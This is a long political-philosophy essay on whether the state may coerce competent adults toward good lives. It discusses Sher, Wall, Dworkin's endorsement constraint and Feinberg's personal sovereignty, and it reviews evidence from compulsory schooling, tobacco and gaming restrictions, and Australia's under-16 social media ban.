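Sher also needs to say what the state should promote, and his theory of the good begins with fundamental human capacities. According to Henning, Sher calls a capacity fundamental if nearly everyone has it and can hardly avoid using it. He finds only three: understanding the world, deciding and acting, and forming social bonds. Even a man who hated school forms beliefs about his boss, makes plans for the weekend and wants somebody's company. For Sher, succeeding at these things makes a person's life better whether or not he cares about doing them well.

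Sher takes his list of goods from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Knowledge and rational activity come directly from the capacities to understand and to act, while being a good parent and having other valuable relationships come from the capacity for social bonds. People can avoid developing their talents, becoming morally good or learning to appreciate beauty, but Sher includes these goods because he thinks they help people achieve the goals they can't avoid. Someone with a sharper moral and aesthetic sense, for instance, notices reasons that other people miss. Sher jokingly calls the theory "poor man's Aristotelianism," since it appeals to human nature without Aristotle's metaphysics.

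Sher therefore wants the state to care about education, committed family relationships, public civility and the quality of the culture. He complains that a steady diet of punk rock and sitcoms leaves people badly equipped to appreciate Mozart or Jane Austen. He also worries that a crude public culture makes people worse at recognizing what goes on in one another's minds. Sypnowich calls such remarks perfectionism's "old fogey" problem, though she thinks his theory could make room for punk rock and tattoos.

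Sher's theory supports coercion less than these complaints might suggest. He counts happiness and enjoyment among life's goods, so by his own standards a law that makes people miserable makes their lives worse in one respect. He also would not force everyone toward supposedly natural goals. He denies that a person who doesn't want children would be better off for using his sexual organs to reproduce, and he uses this point to answer people who condemn homosexuality as unnatural.

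One difficulty with the theory is that a perfectionist state may have little left to do if nearly everyone already pursues these goals. Schefczyk points out that supporters of neutrality, as he understands it, don't object to promoting goals that everyone shares. Sher can reply that some people are much more successful than others in pursuing the same goals. Everyone tries to understand the world, for example, but some people understand it much better than others, and education can make a large difference.

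This reply brings back the disagreement about what counts as success. Kirsten Meyer imagines someone who wins a fortune by gambling and then spends most of his life sunbathing. She doubts that any reasons acceptable to every reasonable person, including him, could justify pushing him toward a more meaningful life. If any could, liberals would have no reason to object, and the perfectionist would have no quarrel with them.

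Sher argues that people have no more reason to be skeptical about what is good than about what is just, and governments act on disputed ideas of justice whenever they set tax rates. But a tax usually settles who gets what, while ordering a sunbather to leave the beach would rest entirely on a judgment about his own life, so he can reasonably ask for a better justification than a taxpayer gets.

The retired man at the slots already uses all three capacities, since he plans his week, knows the machines and enjoys the company of the other regulars. On Sher's theory, he might use them better in a fishing club or a history class, but his present life still contains some of the goods on the list. The more of these goods it contains, the harder it is to override the presumption in favor of liberty.

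In 1997 Sher left open whether it is better for a few people to be outstanding in these goods or for the general level to be higher. But in his reply to the symposium, he concluded that there is reason to distribute them equally, because they are good for the people who have them and people are moral equals. Many perfectionist measures would then have to reach people who are doing badly, which is also what Arneson aims for in his fairness argument.

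### How Sher and Wall measure the loss

Colomer treats Sher, Wall and Raz as the central liberal perfectionists. Sher and Wall both think that opponents of perfectionism exaggerate how much it harms autonomy, but they disagree about what a person loses when he loses autonomy.

For Wall, the farmer driven off his land loses a great deal of autonomy, but on Sher's definition he may lose none. If he sees that he now has good reason to retrain as a mechanic, and does so, he is responding to his reasons as well as he ever did, even though he has lost something else important.

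The same is true of the professional poker player after a casino ban. Sher's definition doesn't capture the loss of her vital option, so someone who relied on it alone could badly underestimate how much the ban harms her. To avoid this, they would also have to count her skill and achievement as separate goods that the ban destroys.

The contented slot player is a harder case for both philosophers. On Wall's account, he may already be autonomous. A ban might make his autonomy more valuable by leading him to better pursuits, but it wouldn't free him from a temptation that was defeating his plans. Sher's definition allows for a larger gain. If the man plays because he has never learned to appreciate anything else, a ban that eventually led him to see the value of other pursuits would make him more autonomous.

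That gives a perfectionist an argument for coercing him that Wall's account doesn't supply, but the argument is hard to use. Following Wall, an official could estimate the man's loss by finding out what he has built his life around and how easily he could replace it. To claim the gain that Sher's definition allows, she would also have to know what reasons he has for living differently, even though he doesn't think he has any.

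## Whether a life can be improved by something the person does not value

The retired man at the slots sees no reason to live differently. Suppose the state closes the casino and makes him attend a weekly history class, which is in fact a better way to spend an afternoon. He goes for ten years and always thinks it a waste of time. Sher's theory implies that his life may have improved anyway, since he now understands more of the world. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka would say that the class has not improved his life.

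They defend the endorsement constraint, which Wall rejects. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, quotes Kymlicka's statement that "no life goes better by being led from the outside" according to values the person doesn't hold. Neither philosopher thinks valuing something is enough to make it good. They believe people want lives that are actually good, and that sincere beliefs about value can be false, so a man who treasures his split pebbles may not benefit from them.

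If the constraint is true, coercion toward the good is self-defeating, however little autonomy it takes away. Suppose the retired man loses 1 point of well-being because the law reduces his autonomy, and the class would add 20 points if he valued it. Because he doesn't value it, it adds nothing. Giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, as Arneson does, can't help, because he receives no benefit to weight. The law may also have kept him from something good that he did value.

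Religious worship is the most persuasive example. Hardly anyone thinks a man gains spiritually from services he attends only to avoid arrest. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on perfectionism notes that critics, including Wall, accuse defenders of the constraint of generalizing too quickly from such cases.

### Stronger and weaker versions

Dworkin and Kymlicka need a strong version of the constraint, on which an activity adds nothing to a person's life unless he values it. A weaker version, the "additive" view, is that valuing an activity makes it better for him. Suppose an afternoon of history is worth 4 points to a man who scorns it and 10 to a man who loves it, while an afternoon at the slots is worth only 2 even to a man who loves slots. On the additive view, moving a slot player who scorns history into a history class gains him 2 points, minus whatever he loses in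 autonomy and good temper. If unloved history were worth 1 point, the move would make him worse off. The additive view therefore makes coercion harder to justify without ruling it out. Hurka (2019), in *A Surprisingly Common Dilemma*, explains that Dworkin rejected the additive view because he saw that it couldn't support a ban on all state perfectionism. That motive doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe the strong version.

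Hurka had earlier called the strong version absurd. In presenting his objection, Sládeček mentions Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who were dissatisfied with works that others consider masterpieces. These examples are weaker than they seem, because the constraint is about what improves the author's life. Kafka's low opinion of his novels doesn't make them bad, but he cared intensely about writing even when the results disappointed him. A better example is a doctor who saves four hundred patients but considers medicine a dull way to pay the mortgage. It would be strange to say her career added nothing to her life because she never thought much of it.

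Another question is what counts as valuing something. The encyclopedia article gives the example of citizens who have no opinion about art and visit museums because the government gives them a tax break. They don't believe that art is worthwhile, but they aren't alienated from it either. If not being alienated is enough, the visits may do them some good. This view supports tax breaks more than fines, because a man who goes to a museum to avoid a fine is more likely to resent the art.

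The answer also depends on when the person has to value the activity, and whether he has to value the activity itself or only his life as a whole. Dworkin said that "no component contributes to the value of a life without endorsement," but he also wrote about whether a person ever endorses the life he leads as better than the one he would otherwise have led. These conditions give different results for the retired man.

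| For him to benefit, he must value | A class he always hates | A class he comes to love | A casino ban, after which he takes up bowling and likes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the activity, while he is doing it | no benefit | benefit only once he loves it | possible benefit |
| the activity, then or later | no benefit | possible benefit from the start | possible benefit |
| his new life more than the old one | benefit only if he prefers the new life anyway | probable benefit | no benefit if he still preferred the slots |
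| nothing, though valuing it helps | possible benefit | larger benefit | possible benefit |

None of the strong versions handles people who change their minds well. Suppose a missionary spends twenty years preaching, loses her faith at fifty, and regrets all of it. If only her attitude at the time matters, her later discovery that she was wasting her life has no bearing on whether those years went well. If only her later attitude matters, twenty years of work she loved were worthless because of something that happened afterward. And if either attitude is enough, a man who is briefly grateful for his forced history class at sixty-eight has benefited from it, even if he despises it again at seventy. A defender could say that the better-informed attitude should count, but someone would have to decide which attitude that is, and perfectionists would bring their own view of what is valuable to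 that decision.

### What the person has to believe

In the 2019 paper, Hurka raises a more basic difficulty about the strong version of the endorsement constraint. On this version, painting improves a woman's life only if she believes that painting is good. She might believe that it is good in itself, whatever anyone thinks of it. But the constraint implies that painting has no value without endorsement, so her belief would be false. It would be odd if her life could go well only because she was mistaken about painting's value.

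She might instead believe that painting is good only when the painter believes it is good. If that painter must believe that painting is good in itself, the required belief is again false. If the painter must believe that painting is good only when the painter believes it is good, we have to ask again what the painter must believe, and so on without end.

A defender might answer that a person can simply believe that painting is good. Hurka grants that this could work for someone with no view about the constraint. A woman who accepts the constraint, however, knows that her painting will be good if she believes it is and worthless if she doesn't. She wants to base her belief on the facts, but whether her painting is good depends on that same belief.

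The natural solution is to separate two kinds of value. Painting could be good whatever a person thinks of it, and her correct belief that it is good could then make it good *for her*. Hurka replies that this defends the constraint but not the argument against perfectionism, because the state would still have a reason to promote good activities, even if they aren't good for the people who take part in them.

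If a perfectionist replies that the history class is good but not good for the retired man, the state can no longer say that it is making him go for his own sake. It would be using his afternoons to increase the amount of historical study in the world. Someone who thinks great art deserves protection even if it benefits nobody may accept that, but Arneson, who sees no reason to preserve a painting that nobody will ever look at, could hardly do so. Hurka's dilemma therefore leaves the version with two kinds of value as a serious threat to perfectionists who want to help the people they coerce. The dilemma also doesn't affect the version that requires only that people not feel alienated, since a person can meet that requirement without any belief about value.

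### Taking away a bad option

Hurka also replies, according to the encyclopedia article, that the constraint has much less force against bans than against compulsory activities. A state that outlaws prostitution still lets people choose among their other options by their own standards. If the retired man takes up bowling after the casino closes, he does so because he likes it, and he can benefit without agreeing that the ban was right.

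This is a good reply to most versions of the constraint, but it fails against the comparative one. A man who enjoys bowling but still thinks his old life was better doesn't endorse the new life as an improvement. The comparative version is hard to believe, though. A smoker who has to quit because his only supplier goes out of business might insist for the rest of his life that he was better off with cigarettes, but he could be wrong.

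Dworkin's further argument against bans rests on his view that a good life is a skillful response to the challenge of a person's circumstances, much as a good performance is a skillful response to a difficult piece of music. He thought a challenge is no better when it "has been narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized by others in advance." A man who avoids gambling because the state has removed every machine hasn't met that part of the challenge.

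Dworkin is right that a man who spends his evenings with his grandchildren because the casino is closed gets no credit for resisting a temptation he never faced. But other people narrow everyone's challenge in advance. Parents choose a child's school and town, and zoning boards decide what anyone can build there. A harder challenge also doesn't always lead to a better performance, since a violinist gains nothing from an audience that throws bottles. Dworkin could say that some limits are part of the challenge, such as those that protect other people's fair shares, while a limit meant to improve the person spoils it. Even so, the man may be responding very well to the circumstances he faces. Arneson has criticized Dworkin's view of the good life, and the encyclopedia article calls the criticism telling.

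*Liberalism and Paternalism*, a critique of Dworkin, objects that he concentrates on profound ethical convictions, when people often hold convictions they haven't thought much about. Sládeček, who is more sympathetic to the constraint than Hurka is, also distinguishes a choice that a person has fitted into her plans from a whim she could easily drop. Overriding the whim doesn't deny that she can run her life. A man who has reflected on playing the slots and concluded that gambling suits him has a view for the state to override, but a man who wandered in one day and kept coming back may not.

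### Endorsement that the state has produced

Many people are later glad that somebody made them do an activity they once hated. In Hurka's example, teachers make schoolchildren read Shakespeare, and some of the children come to love him. As the table shows, the constraint allows this kind of coercion if later endorsement counts. Sher relies on a similar possibility when he argues that threats might eventually increase autonomy.

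Sládeček doubts the example helps perfectionists much. A school that exposes children to a wide range of subjects helps them find something that suits them, and a supporter of neutrality can want that too. He also thinks coercion by the state is harder to justify than coercion by the people around us. A mother who makes her son practice the piano knows him and will probably notice if he is miserable, unlike a ministry that requires a forty-year-old to practice.

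A more troubling problem is that if later endorsement justifies the coercion that produced it, a government can justify almost any coercion by continuing it until people give in. On this view, if a prisoner came out of a reeducation camp praising it, his praise would be evidence that the camp had improved his life.

Dworkin therefore accepted later endorsement only within limits. He didn't count a conversion as genuine if the method behind it had made the person less able to judge the change for himself, and he thought that criminal penalties do this. He was more willing to accept brief, mild compulsion that would do little harm if the endorsement never came, such as making a child take music lessons. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls these limits arbitrary and argues that the law inevitably helps shape people's convictions.

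The charge is unfair as an objection to the limit on length. Anyone who forces an activity on someone in the hope that he will come to like it should consider what happens if he doesn't, and two months of hated piano lessons are a much smaller loss than twenty years of them. The charge is a better objection to the claim about criminal penalties. A man who fears a labor camp may well persuade himself that he loves the regime, because believing it is safer than pretending. It is hard to imagine a $50 fine having that effect. He is more likely to go to choir practice resentfully and find out whether he likes singing.

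Sládeček proposes that the state may influence what people endorse if it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. A person should be able to say that she stopped valuing something because of new evidence, and both her old view and her new one should be her own. That seems right for persuasion, but compulsion needs a further test, because a fine gives her no evidence about what is valuable. One possible test is whether the same treatment would have made her love something worthless. If a town made residents attend choir practice every Tuesday for three years, with cheerful company and a certificate at the end, some might come to love singing. But if it had made them split pebbles under the same conditions, some would probably have become keen on that too. If the proportion of converts were the same, the residents' love of singing would show that people get used to a routine, but not that singing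 had improved their lives.

These tests apply to private influence as well. Sládeček describes girls in a traditional community who will lose their families or their chance of marriage if they pursue higher education. Some of them come to endorse the restrictions, and he thinks the state may show them other ways of life and press the community to change. But if they know about the alternatives and still choose the traditional role, he thinks the state shouldn't penalize them. The retired man may have learned to love slot machines with the help of free drinks and a loyalty card. If endorsement that comes from pressure doesn't count, his might not count either, in which case a defender of the constraint can't use it to protect him. To find out, an official would have to investigate how he came to like the machines, and most people's tastes would fare poorly if they were investigated that way.

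### What a threat does to a motive

George denies that fear of arrest can make a man virtuous, and Gardner makes a similar point about honesty. An honest person tells the truth because it is the truth. If she tells it only to please her friends, improve her reputation or avoid punishment, she isn't showing honesty on that occasion. So a law that punishes lying can get people to tell the truth more often, but it can't directly make them honest.

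Gardner thinks that a woman who tells the truth only because of a threat doesn't show honesty because she has an ulterior motive, not because the motive came from somebody else. If she told the truth only because she had promised to, the motive would be her own, but she would show trustworthiness rather than honesty. Threats can't create prudence either, Gardner argues. A driver who stays away from a fire hydrant to avoid a fine is using the prudence he already has.

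An action done under threat need not be worthless. People often have mixed motives, and a witness may tell the truth partly because it is the truth and partly because she fears a perjury charge. On Gardner's view, she shows both honesty and prudence. We may admire her less than someone who would have told the truth at great risk, but he thinks that is mostly because her way of living is easier, and an easier life can have just as much moral value. A stricter, Kantian view that the fear taints the whole action seems too harsh, since nearly everyone who pays taxes out of civic duty also knows about the penalties.

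People acting under a threat can also show virtues that the threat was never meant to produce. Gardner imagines gangsters who threaten to torture him and his family unless he opens his safe. He swallows a pill that makes him irrational, and the threats stop working, because threats work only on people who still respond to reasons. People who still respond to reasons can also be brave or cowardly, and more or less dependable. So the man whom the town has sent to choir practice may show real patience with the tenor beside him, even though he isn't there voluntarily.

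George Fletcher, a theorist of criminal law, argued that the state can't coherently legislate morality, because moral action requires autonomy and coercion takes it away. Gardner answers that a law can aim to stop people from acting immorally without aiming to make them act from moral motives. A legislature that bans cruelty to animals has succeeded if people stop being cruel, even if some stop only out of fear. This answer is enough for a legal moralist, who wants to prevent the wrong. A perfectionist who wants a gambler to have a better life needs a further argument, because merely not gambling isn't especially good.

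### Health, music and friendship

How much more the law can achieve depends on which good it promotes. Physical health depends almost not at all on a person's attitude toward it. If a government bans cigarettes and a smoker really stops, his lungs begin to recover even if he resents the ban. Some knowledge also benefits people who don't value it. An army might teach a conscript to read although he sees no point in it, and years later he can read the label on a bottle of pills.

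A defender of the constraint can reply that the smoker may not value healthy lungs as such, but he values climbing the stairs to his daughter's apartment. Health and literacy help people because of things they already endorse. A proper test of the constraint would require someone who gains from health but cares about nothing it lets him do, and such a person is hard to imagine. So although compulsion works best for goods like these, a government seldom needs perfectionism to justify promoting them.

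Musical skill is harder to compel. A law could require an hour of piano practice a day, and most people's fingers would become faster and more accurate even if they hated it. But playing well also means listening to how a phrase sounds and wanting it to sound better, and a bored man watching the clock won't do much of that. He might start to after a year or so, once he can play something he likes. His motives could then stay mixed for a long time, like those of a conservatory student who loves Schubert and is also terrified of her examiners. If he never warms to it, he keeps a skill he could take up again later, but he has lost 365 hours a year.

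The versions of the constraint have different implications for this man. If a skill he doesn't love still has some value, he has gained a little, though perhaps less than the hours were worth to him. If he has to value the playing at some point, his practice could have benefited him but didn't. It isn't obvious which is right. Most people would probably say that it is good to be able to play the piano, but would hesitate to say that it had been good for him.

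Compulsion can hardly produce friendship, because a friend cares about the other person for that person's own sake, and a threat supplies the kind of ulterior motive that friendship excludes. If a law fined adults who couldn't show that they had visited a friend that month, a lonely woman might get many more visitors, but she would probably feel lonelier if she learned why they came. Even the strong version of the constraint seems true of friendship, because it makes little sense to say that someone benefits from a friendship with a person he doesn't value. The encyclopedia article mentions friendship as a good that states may damage by trying to promote it directly.

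The law can still make people spend time together. Conscripts and schoolchildren don't choose their company, and many of them make lifelong friends. A legal threat makes them show up, but they become friends because they like each other. At first, motives are often mixed, and a conscript might return to the barracks card game partly because he has nowhere else to go. But if he would drop the other players as soon as he could leave the base, they aren't really his friends.

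A ban can end friendships much more easily than a law can create them, because the state cannot order people to become friends. For example, closing a casino could quickly end the friendships of regulars who have never exchanged phone numbers.

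## What compulsory measures have achieved

The choir, the history class and the town of a hundred gamblers are invented examples, so perfectionists and their critics can both pick numbers that suit them. But governments have compelled millions of real people, and researchers have measured some of the results.

This evidence bears on the philosophers' arguments only indirectly. Legislators passed most of these measures to promote health, safety or employment, and rarely to make people's lives more worthwhile. Several apply to children, whom Mill exempted from his harm principle. Researchers also tend to ask people what they earn or how they feel, but perfectionists think a good life involves more than income or feelings.

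### An extra year of school

In 1947 Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15. The economist Philip Oreopoulos found that the share of children leaving at 14 fell from 57 percent to less than 10 percent within about three years. The law applied to children born after a certain date, so researchers can compare people born just before it with people born just after, who differed in little except the extra schooling.

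It's less clear how much the extra year benefited them. In 2006 Oreopoulos estimated that it raised their later earnings by about 15 percent. In 2010 Paul Devereux and Robert Hart reanalyzed the same survey and found a gain of about 3 percent, with none for women and 4 to 7 percent for men. Damon Clark and Heather Royer studied the 1947 law and a later one that raised the school-leaving age to 16, and found little evidence that either improved people's health. But Oreopoulos reported, using data from several countries, that people kept in school by such laws were less likely to be unhappy as adults.

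None of these studies measured whether the extra year of school helped people understand more of the world at fifty, which is what a perfectionist would most like to know. Earnings are a poor substitute, because they would show no benefit for a woman who learned to love novels at 14 and then took the factory job she would have taken anyway. The British case shows that a state can get almost every child into a classroom, but the evidence that their lives went better is mixed, and we can't infer from it what would happen if the state sent adults back to school.

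### A ban on cigarettes

South Africa banned all tobacco sales from late March to mid-August 2020 as part of its response to COVID-19. Samantha Filby, Kirsten van der Zee and Corné van Walbeek, researchers at the University of Cape Town, conducted a large online survey of smokers and found that about 9 percent had quit. Among those who kept smoking, about 93 percent had bought cigarettes despite the ban, at prices that had risen by 250 percent on average.

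Nine percent of a country's smokers is a lot of people, and those who stayed off cigarettes probably gained years of life. But about ten times as many kept smoking and paid much more for it. Arneson's fairness argument required far higher compliance in the town of a hundred gamblers, though the real gain from quitting may be larger than in that example.

Smokers who were angry about the ban may have been more likely to answer the survey, and those who expected the ban to end soon had little reason to quit. Cigarettes are also very addictive and easy to smuggle. A ban on slot machines might work better because a two-hundred-pound machine is harder to smuggle, but that advantage wouldn't extend to a ban on casino apps.

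### China's limits on gaming

A digital service ought to be easier to restrict than cigarettes, because the company that runs it can block users. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* describes how, in November 2019, the Chinese government told game companies to make players register under their real names and to limit minors to 90 minutes of play on ordinary days and three hours on official holidays. In 2021 it tightened the limit to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

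The largest test of China's 2019 playtime rules, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, used more than seven billion hours of playing time from 2.4 billion player profiles. Heavy play did not fall after the rules took effect. If anything, an individual player became slightly more likely to play heavily in a given week.

This result is weaker evidence about teenagers than it seems, because the comparison covered Chinese player profiles in general and so mixed minors with adults whom the rules didn't affect. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat a change as practically significant only if the odds of heavy play roughly doubled or halved. Suppose that minors made up a tenth of heavy players and that half of them stopped. Heavy play would fall by only 5 percent overall, far too little to meet that threshold. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt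 that the rules transformed Chinese gaming, but they could still have led many 14-year-olds to play less.

Even perfect enforcement might not have done much for mental health. *How much gaming is too much?* found that playing up to 26 hours a week did not appear to be a problem for most people, while longer hours were associated with more psychological distress. China's limit of an hour and a half a day, or ten and a half hours a week, therefore also forbids much play that seems harmless. The paper also argues that collective limits like China's might do more harm than good, partly by stigmatizing players and encouraging them to break the rules.

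A perfectionist could reply that twenty hours of games a week is a waste of a childhood even for a cheerful child. She may be right, but studies of distress can't show that. She would need to know what the children did with the freed time, because a boy who switches from games to short videos hasn't gained much.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia's law is newer, and researchers began collecting data before it took effect. Since December 10, 2025, social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and the government announced plans in June 2026 to double the maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty, so the worry about subjecting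 a person to threats applies less directly to a child, who only loses an option, than to a gambler facing a fine.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents around the start of the ban and again about three months later. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation.

| | Before | Three months after |
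|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who supported the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

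The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the number using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Children can watch many videos without logging in, or use somebody else's account. The regulator had earlier reported a much bigger drop in account ownership, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). Figures that come from parents may be unreliable, since a third of parents in the later survey didn't know what their children were doing.

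The survey followed the same children over time but had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the law from those of the season. Children reported doing more homework in the second round, for example, but the first took place around the end of the Australian school year.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to solve this problem by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The groups should be alike except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would probably be due to the law. They followed up 408 adolescents and found no clear jump.

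But the study was unlikely to detect an effect unless it was enormous. The main comparison of daily use relied on 87 teenagers close to the age limit. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a margin of error that ran from a 92-point difference in one direction to an 83-point difference in the other. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 points. The study would almost certainly have missed the effect of a law that persuaded one teenager in ten to stop using social media every day, though that would be a considerable success.

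Some of the simpler figures are more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 percent among those who were 16 or older at the second survey, so the gap grew from 2 points to 20. The law may explain part of the widening, but the groups were small, and some of the older teenagers had probably just become old enough to hold accounts legally.

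### How children kept their accounts

Most Australian children who stayed on social media didn't need sophisticated workarounds. In the regulator's survey, half of those who still had an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Eighteen percent said it had guessed their age wrong, and 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over. Barnes and colleagues found that 15 to 19 percent of the under-16s had used a fake account, while only 2 or 3 percent had hidden their location with a virtual private network or a proxy server.

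The results from the first three months mainly reflect how hard companies tried, and many didn't try very hard. By March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Stricter checks may work better. Visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30 to 50 percent after age checks began, according to research that Barnes and colleagues cite, although British subscriptions to some virtual private networks rose more than tenfold.

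Later reports from Australia conflict. Meta said in December 2026 that it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s in the law's first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That is a large number for a country of about 28 million people, but it doesn't show how many children left, because a child can have several accounts or open a new one the next day.

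Data from Qustodio, which sells parental control software, suggest that many Australian under-16s returned to social media despite the ban. Their use fell when the ban began and then climbed, according to eNCA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s after ban* (2026). The Irish Times' *Australian teens returning to TikTok after ban, data shows* (2026) reported that by July, 26 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds were on TikTok, one percentage point below the rate before the ban, and that use among 10- to 12-year-olds was higher than before. Qustodio's customers are parents who pay to monitor their children, so their households may not be typical. The company also stands to gain from news that a government ban isn't enough. Even so, its data come closer to recording what children do than a survey that relies on their memory and honesty.

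The rebound matters for perfectionists who hope that compulsion will change people's tastes, because children who had discovered in January that they preferred football or drawing would have had little reason to return to TikTok by July.

### Well-being and what replaced the lost time

The regulator found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or general well-being after three months. The children spent about as much time as before on sports, music and seeing friends in person. They used messaging apps and played online games more often, and more of them used Pinterest, which the regulator hadn't listed as a restricted platform. Barnes and colleagues found a more hopeful result, with more teenagers thinking they spent extra time outdoors than thinking they spent less. But people aren't very good at judging how their own habits have changed, as these teenagers were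 doing.

These findings don't show whether keeping children off social media does them good, because most of the children weren't kept off it. The regulator says much the same about its own results, and did not expect large changes so soon.

Another reason to doubt that the benefits will be large is that broad reviews of the research have found only small links between social media use and adolescent mental health (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, 2026). An Australian study that followed children over several years supports the law more, with findings that suggest some value in waiting until children are older before giving them accounts, according to the Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters*. If the average effect is small, a few vulnerable children might still gain a lot, while most lose a convenient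 way to talk to their friends.

Well-being scores can't settle for a perfectionist whether a compulsory measure has improved people's lives. A girl who replaced two hours of scrolling with two hours of reading novels might report no change in happiness, sleep or self-esteem, but Sher would probably say that her life had improved. The Australian surveys recorded how often children did homework, art or sports, which is closer to what he cares about than a happiness score, but they didn't record whether the children became good at anything.

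### A change in the surroundings

The most interesting Australian result for perfectionists may be the change in what children believed about one another. The share who thought that most kids their age use social media fell by 11 percentage points, although actual use fell by only about 4 points. Fewer children thought that those without it were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed. One teenager told the regulator that not having social media bothered them less now that fewer of their friends had it.

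Wall hopes for this kind of change when he writes about improving a society's ethical environment. A child who gives up Instagram alone may lose touch with her friends, but if the whole class gives it up, they can find another way to meet. No single family can bring that about, so the state has a reason to do more than advise parents. That reason doesn't have to be perfectionist, though, because many children might prefer that everyone quit, even if none of them wants to quit first.

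The law may not have caused the change, either. The regulator suggests that news coverage and conversations at home and in schools could explain it, since relatively few children had lost their accounts. If so, a public campaign might have produced much of the same change without threatening anybody.

### Who paid, and who approved

Before the ban, 44 percent of the children expected it to affect them badly. Three months in, only 20 percent said it had, 12 percent said it had helped them, and 65 percent had noticed no effect. Some of those it had affected badly found it harder to keep in touch with people. One had worried beforehand about losing the Snapchat group where staff at work swapped shifts. These harms were modest partly because so few children obeyed. Strict enforcement would presumably increase both the harms and any benefits.

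The increase in parents who didn't know about their children's social media use is more worrying. A 12-year-old who isn't supposed to be on an app may be slower to tell her mother that a stranger there is frightening her. Parents may also have paid closer attention before the ban, when it was constantly in the news.

It is too early to say whether the children will come to endorse the law. Two-thirds of parents supported it both before and after it began, but it was the children who lost their accounts, and the regulator hasn't yet asked them whether they approve. The headline of the Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia social media ban* says that most parents and children reported benefits for children's mental health. That is hard to reconcile with the regulator's survey, in which 12 percent of children said the law had helped them, though the two surveys may have asked quite different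 questions. The institute also found that 46 percent of children said the ban had pushed them toward other platforms.

The regulator plans to ask children in later surveys whether they support the law, and to keep following them until the end of 2027. By then many will be over 16 and free to open an account, and their choices may be better evidence than their stated opinions of the law.

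## Whether competent adults have a right against being improved by force

Suppose a law like Australia's applied to adults, and years of surveys showed that people read more, saw more of their friends and lost very little autonomy, just as a perfectionist would hope. A man who resented the law could accept these findings and still object that nobody else had the right to make the decision for him.

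His complaint resembles a complaint about trespass. If a stranger lets himself into your house while you're at work, naps on the sofa and leaves everything as he found it, he has done you no harm, but he has wronged you because you have the right to decide who comes in. He would still have wronged you if he had also fixed a dripping tap. Critics of the harm principle use harmless trespass to argue that a principle of personal sovereignty makes appeals to harm unnecessary. In the chapter *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), Wall replies that the two principles complement each other and that neither has priority.

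Wall accepts that sovereignty has some weight. His estimate that a ban takes away little autonomy doesn't address the man's complaint, because it measures liberty only as part of what is good for us.

### A person as a small country

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, modeled this right on a state's sovereignty over its territory. Even if a government makes foolish decisions about its farms and schools, its neighbors may not invade to correct them. Likewise, each competent adult has a domain in which he alone decides. For Feinberg, it includes his body, his privacy, his property and at least the large decisions about how to live, such as what career to enter, whom to marry, and which skills and virtues to cultivate. Following Mill, he excludes decisions that directly affect other people's interests.

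Feinberg describes a hard-working bachelor who could spend his evenings improving his talents, but instead drinks himself into a stupor alone every night and gets up fresh for work. Feinberg compares forcing such a man to improve himself to one country forcibly intervening in another because it wasn't doing enough to improve its own culture, which he thinks would be preposterous. The retired man at the slots could make much the same objection to a perfectionist.

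A person's sovereignty depends on who makes the decisions about his life, not on how many options he has. Feinberg imagines people dragging a man, kicking and struggling, out of a police state and into a liberal democracy. The man now has many more options, but if he is a competent adult who preferred to stay, they have violated his right to run his own life.

A person can also use this right to choose a life in which she will have little say, for example by freely entering a polygamous marriage. Even if she wouldn't live autonomously afterward, she chooses that life autonomously, and anyone who stops her violates her autonomy at the moment she chooses. Similarly, if Canada's parliament voted to join the United States and other countries prevented it by threats, they would violate Canada's sovereignty even while preserving its independence.

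Wall and Feinberg could therefore agree on how much autonomy a woman would lose over her lifetime by entering a marriage and still disagree about whether the state may forbid it.

### Being wrong and being overruled

Ronald Dworkin defended a right to what he called ethical independence. A government violates this right when it restricts people's freedom because it considers one way of living better in itself than another. Under this right, a government could close a casino to stop money laundering, but not because playing slot machines is a poor way to spend one's life. Even a small restriction can violate the right, since a $5 fine can rest on the same judgment as a $5,000 one.

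Jonathan Quong argues that paternalistic laws treat citizens as if they couldn't pursue their own good effectively, and so deny them the moral status of free and equal persons. Mang (2015), in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, notes that opponents of perfectionism make this kind of objection to gentle measures too. The objection is stronger against coercion, because a person facing a fine must comply or pay and can't simply stay away, as they could from a subsidized concert.

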